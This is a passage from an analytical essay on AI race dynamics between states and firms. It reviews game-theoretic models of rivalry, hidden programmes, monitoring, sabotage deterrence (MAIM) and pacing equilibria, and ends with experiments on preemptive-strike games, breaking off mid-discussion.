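A very simple contest model can take this into account. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the leader spends y and the rival spends x, and the rival's chance of winning is its share of the total, x/(x + y). Let V be how much better winning would be for the rival than losing. The rival's expected gain is then

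Vx/(x + y) − x

The rival should keep spending until one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. Its best reply to the leader is therefore

x = √(Vy) − y

With V = 100 and y = 25, the rival spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. If the leader then expands to y = 64 and V stays at 100, the rival cuts its spending to 16 and its chance of winning falls to 20%, which is the effect advocates of concentration hope for.

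But a stronger leader can do more harm to a defeated rival, so its build-up may make losing worse. If the build-up raises V to 225, the rival spends 56, more than twice as much as before. The break-even value of V is about 124, so in this example the build-up discourages the rival if it raises the rival's stakes by less than about a quarter, and spurs it on if it raises them by more. The leader can't learn from its own spending figures how far the build-up raises those stakes.

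A rival can spend more and still be less likely to win. At V = 225, the rival's chance is about 47%, slightly below the 50% it started with, and V would have to reach 256 to bring it back to 50%. An advocate could therefore say that the leader has become a little safer. But the leader now spends two and a half times as much as it did at the start, and the two sides together spend 120 instead of 50. If much of the danger in AI comes from developers hurrying, the leader's small gain is not worth that increase in spending.

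To deter the rival from spending anything in this example, the leader has to spend at least as much as the rival thinks winning is worth (y ≥ V). A government that believes its survival is at stake might value winning very highly. It might also lack the money to act on that value, and the formula doesn't account for budgets.

Denying inputs to the rival can be more effective than expansion alone. Suppose export controls double the cost of each unit of the rival's effort, so that its best reply becomes √(Vy/2) − y. With V at 225 and y at 64, the rival's effort falls from 56 to about 21, which is less than before the leader expanded. This supports the strategy as long as the controls don't persuade the rival that it has more to lose.

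### When second place becomes less bearable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) adds the risk of catastrophe. In this RAND model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first, which is worth A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to q, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

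Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − q, so it gains (0.5 − q)(A − B) and pays c. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile if

(0.5 − q)(A − B) > c

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, although both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is larger, they are in a coordination game much like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

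The two countries are identical, so the model has no leader. It still bears on concentration, because a leader's plans can change B, the value of coming second. Suppose A is 100, q is 0.25 and c is 18. If B is 40, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains 15 and loses 18, so restraint can hold. If the likely winner makes it clear that second place will be worth only 20, the gain rises to 20 and both countries accelerate. Each then expects 42, instead of the 60 it would have expected if both had held back. A leader could also raise B by credibly promising to share the benefits of AGI, without giving up any of its lead in capability.

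In this model, a country should always accelerate if it expects its rival to. This is because the model assumes that both countries bear c in full as soon as either one accelerates, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might create more risk than one, which would change the game.

Another version of the model has many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. The countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime, and if one breaks an agreement, both accelerate from then on. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant, because there are more rounds in which both can benefit from cooperating. A leader whose build-up makes AGI look imminent would therefore weaken restraint even if it changed nothing else. But this result holds only if mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than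 mutual acceleration, which is doubtful if faster development also brings in more revenue. Each side must also be able to detect cheating, because otherwise the threat of punishment won't deter it.

### A leader that can afford to pause

To see how the size of a lead affects the choice, one needs a model in which the countries differ. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have a front-runner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses to make its system safe. Four quantities determine what they do:

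- Δ is the capability gap between them.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. At C = 1, the catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, the country with more capability almost always wins.

In this model, the winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Only the winner's choice affects the danger, so unlike in the RAND model, a country can reduce it by pausing unilaterally, provided it still wins.

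Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, either outcome is stable, so each country pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake a cautious leader. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which describes hostile countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

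| Gap (Δ) | Front-runner's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 98% | none | none | below 4.1 | above 4.1 |

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the countries are neck and neck, which gives someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously a real argument for a large lead. The results support this in one sense. C measures how bad governments consider a loss of control relative to how good they consider a safe win. At parity, a mutual race remains possible until C reaches 8.9, but with a gap of 0.2 it is possible only below 1.4. If C is 6, two equal countries might or might not manage to pause,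 whereas a country with a moderate lead and its rival both would.

At a smaller gap of 0.1, racing is the only stable outcome over a wider range than at parity, because the laggard no longer wants to match a pause and the front-runner is not yet safe enough to pause alone. A country trying to pull away from an equal rival might have to pass through this gap on the way to a large lead. If governments are only moderately afraid, with C at 3, a large lead also does harm. Equal countries could agree to pause, but a laggard facing a gap of 0.2 races whatever the front-runner does. It has little to lose by gambling, since it will almost certainly come second otherwise.

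In the model, pausing also does rather little harm to the leader's chances. At a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins about 62% of the time. Such a pause is more like careful development than a halt, since a leader that really stopped would give the laggard time to overtake it. The model therefore probably makes a large lead look somewhat safer than it would be.

Lowering W makes it easier for countries to pause. At parity, mutual restraint becomes possible once C reaches 0.8 if W is 0.7, but only once C reaches 1.6 if W is 1. Uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because neither side can be very confident that racing would bring victory. Pre-emptive concentration increases Δ, but it also increases W if it convinces the laggard that losing would be ruinous, and the two effects can work against each other.

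Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show concern, but a government can set up an institute without being willing to pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. However, anyone can check that the paper's thresholds follow from its stated assumptions.

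### Whether a lead compounds or erodes

The models above concern a rival's decisions, but Premise 3, that a leader can keep its lead, also depends on forces that neither side fully controls. In another RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would grow by itself. A leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies. Whether the gap is widening or narrowing matters more than its size at any one time.

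Sytsma models the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. These gaps tend to close when knowledge spreads, followers imitate the leader, markets become saturated or rivals invest. Sytsma identifies three ways a lead might grow instead. Better AI could speed up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. Wider use could produce experience that improves the technology, which would encourage still wider use. Or the leader could spend its extra income on hardware, which would let it use more AI and earn still more.

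The lead can grow through wider use even if technology leaks to the follower. This happens when the feedback from use to quality, multiplied by the feedback from quality to use, exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If each gap would close at 0.2 a year, the product of the rates is 0.04, so two feedbacks of 0.25 each, with a product of about 0.06, are enough to make the lead grow. In the simulations, this rarely continues for long, because a growing economy runs short of hardware and the reinvestment of income takes over.

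Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, with widely varying assumptions. The gap between leader and follower tended to close in about a fifth of them. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted.

These results depend heavily on one assumption. Sytsma drew uniformly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50 to set the rate at which a technology lead reinforces itself, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed a positive rate, meaning that leads grow on their own. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps and, by a rough calculation, nearly four in five of them ended in such a gap, compared with about one in twenty of the other runs. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that AI leads compound, but much better evidence that the outcome depends on whether AI can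 accelerate its own improvement and whether the leader can keep the benefit to itself.

The simulations also suggest that enlarging a lead does less than its advocates suppose. When investment adjusted quickly, a head start of 24 months instead of three raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share in which the gap tended to close stayed at about a fifth. A longer head start made growing gaps more extreme but did not turn shrinking gaps into growing ones. If the feedbacks are weak, a leader that enlarges its advantage mostly gains time, which could still be useful, for example for safety work.

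Sytsma next asked what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. In general, acting early mattered more than acting forcefully. Sytsma's summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

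This is a problem for premise 4, because a rival government that believed the model would not give up when it saw the leader pull ahead. It would try to obstruct the leader as soon as possible, especially if it expected an intelligence explosion, which is also when the leader most wants to expand. However, Sytsma sets the follower's policies in the simulations instead of letting the follower choose them. To obstruct the leader, the follower also needs some control over the leader's supplies, whereas in AI the leading country has been the one restricting chips.

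The results are further limited by the assumptions that AI can do everything human workers do, that nobody loses control of it, and that success is measured by income rather than military power. Another assumption is that the forces that help a follower catch up do not strengthen as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if they did, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would settle at a very large but finite size.

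### What the models leave out

The most important omission from the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues is any connection between how much the leader builds and the value of winning. In both, that value is a fixed number that the modeller chooses in advance and can change only by hand. Premise 4 depends on the missing connection, which is the security dilemma.

The AI models also have only two players, so a frightened state cannot seek allies. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. Sytsma's model labels its two economies "blocs", but their members cannot change sides. The models also don't let a rival respond to a build-up with force, which Katzke and Futerman considered one of the rival's most likely responses. A model that lets the trailing state only race or pause will tend to make a large lead look safer than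 it is.

Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American administration, which faces an election every four years, may make choices that help its party but harm the country. A company could likewise benefit from a race that its government would do better to avoid.

Finally, the models assume that both sides know roughly where they stand. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, and guess that more uncertainty would make pausing more attractive. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information about payoffs and risks. But a leader worried about an unseen rival doesn't know the size of the gap or what the rival thinks it stands to lose, and the rival it most wants to discourage may not have been watching the build-up.

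## Models in which the rival's progress is hidden

### Secret arming and mistaken war

Political scientists were modelling hidden rivals long before anyone worried about AI, mostly with weapons programmes in mind. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a weaker state that may want to arm and a stronger one that would like to stop it. In outline, the game has four steps:

1. The weaker state decides whether to pay for a programme that would shift the balance of power once it was complete.
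2. The stronger state receives a noisy signal of that decision, such as an intelligence report.
3. The stronger state either attacks, which is costly but stops any programme, or waits.
4. If it waits, any programme that exists succeeds, and the weaker state can demand much more than before.

If the signal is perfect, there is no war. When the shift in power would hurt the stronger state more than a war would, the stronger state will attack if the weaker state arms. The weaker state knows this, so it doesn't arm. When the shift would hurt less, the stronger state tolerates it. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can be deterred from making, and not from economic growth. They therefore dispute the view, generally held by earlier scholars, that such a shift is enough to cause a preventive war.

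This result does not hold when the weaker state can arm in secret. If the stronger state never attacks without proof, the weaker state is tempted to arm secretly and reveal the new balance of power once it is in place. But if the weaker state is sure to arm, the stronger one should attack even without proof. If the stronger state always attacks, the weaker one gains nothing by arming, and if the weaker state therefore never arms, the stronger one has no reason to attack. No pair of fixed policies is stable, so the weaker state arms some of the time and the stronger state attacks some of the time on inconclusive evidence. Some of those attacks hit a country with no weapons programme, as the American invasion of Iraq did in 2003.

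The stronger state is willing to attack when the chance of a programme, multiplied by the harm the power shift would do, exceeds the harm it would suffer from war. A less harmful war can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks. If war would do a fifth as much harm as the feared shift, a 20% chance of a programme is enough for the state to attack, and four in five attacks made at that level of suspicion are mistaken. If war would do a fiftieth as much harm, a 2% chance is enough, and 49 in 50 attacks made at that level are mistaken.

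*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022) mentions three related models. In the first, states that others perceive as weak tend to arm in private because they hope for better terms later. In the second, states keep their capabilities secret even when doing so makes war more likely. Both findings support premise 2, that a rival could reach decisive power unnoticed, because the states with most to gain from hiding are the ones a leader is least likely to be watching. In the third model, the stronger state's estimate of how soon a programme will be finished predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. For AI, that estimate would be very uncertain.

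### How much an alarm should count

Even if a leader in AI never considers war, it faces the same decision about how much evidence it needs before it builds more data centres, restricts more exports or sabotages a laboratory. The following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a given country has a 10% chance of having a hidden programme. The leader's monitoring catches 80% of programmes but also raises a false alarm for 20% of countries without one. Among 1,000 such countries, 100 have programmes, and the monitoring catches 80 and misses 20. It also raises false alarms for 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the chance of a programme from 10% to 31%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to 2.7%, because 20 of the remaining 740 countries have a programme.

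Suppose the leader loses 20 by acting and 100 if a rival succeeds. If action always works, the leader should act when the chance that a rival has a programme is above 20/100, or 20%. The leader therefore acts when its monitoring raises an alarm and holds back when it doesn't. The monitoring is useful even though there is no programme in 69% of the cases where the leader acts on an alarm.

If the rival's success would mean a loss of 1,000, because the rival would dominate the leader for good, the threshold for acting falls to 2%. Without an alarm, the chance is still 2.7%, so the leader acts whether or not there is an alarm, and 90% of its actions have no target. Premise 1, that a large enough lead is decisive, can therefore make the case for pre-emptive concentration insensitive to evidence.

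Better monitoring would let the evidence affect the leader's decision again. If false alarms stay at 20%, the system would have to catch about 86% of programmes for the leader to hold back after silence. If the rival's success would mean a loss of 10,000, the system would have to catch nearly 99%. The initial guess matters too, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. If the chance of a hidden programme is 5% instead of 10%, silence lowers it to 1.3%, and the leader holds back even when the loss is 1,000.

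The calculation so far assumes that acting against an innocent country does no harm beyond its cost of 20. Premise 4, that expansion prevents more rivals than it creates, depends partly on whether this is true. Suppose instead that acting against an innocent country has a 3% chance of turning it into a rival that later succeeds. Acting without an alarm then removes a 2.7% risk and creates a 2.9% risk. Higher stakes can't justify this, because they make both risks worse in the same proportion. The leader should still act on an alarm, since that removes a 31% risk and creates one of about 2%. Anyone who advocates acting without any sign of a rival therefore has to show that the action provokes almost nobody, not just that a rival would be terrible.

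### Restraint when progress becomes visible late

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back on AI development without a government forcing them to. Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races. In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed, and sets the highest level of capability that carries no danger. While the more capable firm is above that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. The risk stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the safe level.

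Fudenberg and Koh compare two equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind still develops at full speed, but the leader pauses at some point until safety research or its rival has caught up. When both firms are at the threshold, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. The danger enters as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does. The results are:

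- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Two firms that slow down together each lose some growth but avoid the damage from the other's progress, so each loses only (1 − g)(α − β) on net. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival will race regardless, and a leader that slows down until it is caught ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to keep the race going.

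The pacing equilibrium offers little support for seeking an unassailable lead, because a leader that paces in this model ends up level with its rival. Aschenbrenner's leader, by contrast, would use only part of its lead on safety. If safety research is too far behind when the game starts, the model's leader doesn't pause at all.

AI companies use models internally that outsiders have not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a model and when that model becomes visible to the rival and starts to earn profits and create risk. A firm that secretly exceeds the pace can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. Even after the rival starts racing too, the first firm keeps a lasting lead of (1 − g) times the lag, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

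How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to an illustrative case with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold:

| Hazard | Stable patterns with no lag | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
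| 1.2 | Pacing | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, but raising the hazard by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, lets the firms tolerate a lag about seven times as long. With any lag, it is also possible that both firms race, even at a hazard of 1.2.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Such disclosure would shorten the lag and so make cheating less attractive.

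A rival that stays hidden indefinitely is like a rival with an endless lag. Restraint then lasts only where the hazard is above (1 − g)α, because there a firm can do best by going slowly whatever it thinks the other is doing. In this model, anyone who favors racing an unseen rival is in effect betting that the hazard from AI itself is no higher than that. The comparison isn't exact, since each firm in the model knows the other exists and they start from a history they both know.

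*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) presents a companion model in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk outgrows the extra profit. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. Racing forever then becomes one possible outcome, and it is certain to end in disaster.

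Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster even when both are rational. A leader that imagines a hidden rival and assumes the worst about it is in a similar position. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make early stopping unstable, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

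### When it is safer not to know

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

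A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams with that level of enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
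| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing about their position all choose the same moderate or high level of safety. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every capability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Secrecy about rivals does not always reduce the danger. If enmity is only 0.5 and μ is 0.4, the chance of disaster is about 82% when each team knows only its own capability and 73% when all capabilities are public.

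The public case offers an argument for a large lead, because the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes more precautions as its lead grows, and once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, it takes all of them and still wins. But the lead has to be visible, because the second team gives up only when it can see that catching up would require too much risk. A lead over an unseen rival doesn't have this effect. The model also assigns leads at random, so building one up can't alarm anyone or increase their enmity.

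Emery and colleagues traced the harmful effect of information to two strong assumptions made by Armstrong and colleagues. The first is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. The second is that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster.

In Emery and colleagues' own model, the better team's chance of winning depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of victory. When capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close start cutting corners. In very decisive races the added corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In less decisive races the reverse is usually true, and public information becomes safer than private information. The race becomes more dangerous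 when the loser's system can also cause a disaster, partly because laggards take more risks and partly because each side leaves the safety work to the other.

This weakens the argument for secrecy, because skill and resources seldom guarantee victory in a real technology race. Emery and colleagues also cite a model of a contest over time in which laggards work harder when they can't see their rivals' progress than when they know they are behind.

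Visibility does more good in Fudenberg and Koh's models mainly because each firm can change course after seeing what the other has done. If one cheats, the other can respond by racing, and fear of that response keeps both slow. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions only once, as do Emery and colleagues', so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also compete for profits that grow gradually, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams compete for a single prize.

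AI development has so far involved years of repeated decisions, which favours the newer models. But if a government came to believe the next training run would decide the race, its choice would be much more like the single choice in *Racing to the Precipice*.

### Inspection and sabotage

If visibility helps, inspection is the obvious remedy, but governments often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why. An agreement to limit arms needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal where a state's forces are and how to defeat them. Arms control is possible only when monitoring can reassure one side without making the other dangerously vulnerable, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is uncommon. With AI, an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a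 forbidden model may also learn where it is, how it is powered and how far its owner has progressed, which would be very useful to someone planning to destroy it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this kind of vulnerability could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, because that state might lose control of its system or, if it kept control, threaten their survival. The sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. A government that foresees this won't make the bid. They argue that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation, because sabotaging a project is easy compared with protecting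 one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will not tolerate a "strategic monopoly", because it would upset the nuclear balance and leave everyone else at the leader's mercy. If they are right, pre-emptive concentration is self-defeating. But they still want states to compete. They also recommend keeping chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, making more AI chips at home, and adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces.

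MAIM resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's result, where the threat of attack deters a programme that everyone can see. The threat is much less useful against a programme that nobody sees in time, because the saboteur has to learn of it, judge that it is close to success and act before the new system can protect its owner. If the saboteur's information is poor, MAIM leads to the other case in their result, mistaken attacks on projects that threatened no one.

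Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes this objection among several others in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. In his view, the worst problem is that each side would study the other with near paranoia, and the outcome could be what he and two colleagues had earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

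Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this. They want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent to one another, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. An escalation ladder that starts with minor cyberattacks might warn a rival without destroying hundreds of targets. They also list watching rival projects and defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI strategy, which need continual adjustment and have no technical fix. The proposed measures would help against a known rival that cooperates, but would do little about a programme whose owner wants to hide it. Coe and Vaynman also expect states to resist the transparency these measures rely on.

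The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the choices of the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Sabotage has a worse outcome here than in MAIM, because the threat doesn't stop the contest and both sides carry it out. Repetition often makes cooperation easier, as it did in Abraham and colleagues' model, so its effect depends heavily on the payoffs. Root finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could still give the two countries a reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI.

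In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They also judged that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. This is plausible, though not based on measurement, because a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have new means of attack, whereas a state that fears a rival's AGI has to guess when the decisive moment will come.

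If that is right, critics of pre-emptive concentration may have focused too much on the frightened follower. A leader with an unassailable lead will keep looking for anyone who might end it, and its monitoring will be as imperfect as before.

### Preparing for a rival nobody has found

Under Mazarr's own proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would improve their intelligence on AI progress. The United States would continue to invest so as not to fall decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to harm, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery plans and AI facilities that could survive an attack. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

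In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have a similar aim. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons rather than by trying to win the race or slow it down.

This approach suits the problem of unseen rivals better than sabotage or export controls do, because a government can protect a power grid without knowing who might attack it. It also works with much less accurate monitoring. In the illustration above, the leader acted even without an alarm because a rival's success would mean a loss of 1,000. If better defences cut that loss to 500, the threshold for acting would rise from 2% to 4%, and a leader that received no alarm could wait. Purely defensive measures, like the passive invulnerability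 that Jervis preferred, are also unlikely to frighten a country into starting a programme.

Mazarr wants the United States to be transparent enough to reassure China, but his protective measures include hiding and dispersing parts of the US AI infrastructure. These aims conflict because hiding a data centre from missiles also hides it from inspectors. If both countries hid parts of their infrastructure, each would find it harder to tell whether the other was holding back, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hardening data centres and building backup sites would interfere less with inspection than concealment would.

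How much resilience helps also depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If he is right, other countries would have some time to adapt to a rival that appeared unexpectedly. But if progress is sudden, and premise 1 is true in its strongest form, hardened power grids and spare data centres might not be much use against the first country to develop superintelligence.

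## Experiments and war games

The models above mostly assume how frightened players will behave. Psychologists and economists have tested these assumptions by paying people to play games in which either player can harm the other first and, more recently, games in which players race to develop a technology. Other researchers have run war games in which people act as governments and companies competing over AI.

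### Striking out of fear

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes a "preemptive strike game" that the three researchers had introduced in 2013. Two strangers at separate computers each hold 1,500 yen and have a minute to decide whether to push a button. If neither pushes it, both keep their money. Whoever pushes first pays 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000 yen and stops the other from pushing. Nobody can make money by pushing, so the only motives are spite and fear. Almost half of the participants pushed. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, one participant in 26 used it.

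The results suggest that players could reasonably expect the other side to want to strike, although Simunovic writes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, that they could not. Let p be the chance that the other player pushes, and suppose that if both push, each is equally likely to be faster. Pushing then costs 100 + 450p yen on average and waiting costs 1,000p, so pushing is cheaper whenever p is above 18%. Almost half the participants pushed, so pushing was a sensible way for a player to protect their money, although everyone would have kept more if nobody had pushed.

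Mifune and colleagues repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, giving each player 1,000 yen (about $9) and cutting the victim's loss to 500 yen. That raised the break-even point to 33%. Only 19.3% of the students struck, so striking lost money on average. The two experiments differed in other ways, such as the time limit, but the result fits Jervis's view that the security dilemma is milder when a state can survive being caught at a disadvantage. An AI leader that makes second place look ruinous gives its rivals incentives closer to those in the first version of the game, where the victim lost more.

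*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a longer game, in which two players build up earnings over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and can't strike back. Four versions of the game separated spite, fear of spite and trust. The study found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and trust between the players made them considerably less hostile. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear led up to 80% of participants to strike. Fear seems to drive attacks between groups too. *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) found that people could reliably be provoked into harming an outside group, and attributes both retaliation and pre-emption to defensive intentions.

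Fear does not explain every strike. In a later experiment, reported in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 56.5% of participants struck when both players could, and 32.4% struck when their partner could not. In a version with an added defensive button, when both players could strike, only 13% attacked, while 46% chose the defensive button and 41% did nothing. *War or Peace?* describes a similar test with American, Chinese and Japanese participants. In each country, more than half of those who had attacked switched to the defensive button when it was available, whatever their partner's nationality. Some still attacked, including 15% of the 106 Chinese participants when facing a Japanese partner and 24% of the 99 Japanese participants when facing a Chinese one.

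These results favour Mazarr's proposal to make societies harder to harm, because most people who fear an attack will choose protection over striking first if protection is available. It is less clear that AI will offer governments anything as dependable as a defensive button.

### What a head start did to both players

The experiment closest to the question of a lead is the one in *Arms Races and Conflict*. Abbink and colleagues paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. For AU$1.50, a player could also strike. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the other's past earnings and 90% of the other's future ones. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both, and a weaker player who struck ruined only themselves. The researchers compared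 four versions:

| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

The head start reduced spending on rockets by two-thirds, roughly as advocates of a large lead would predict. Part of the fall came from strikes that ended the arms race early. But among pairs that stayed at peace, spending was also lower with a head start (AU$3.17) than without one (AU$10.38).

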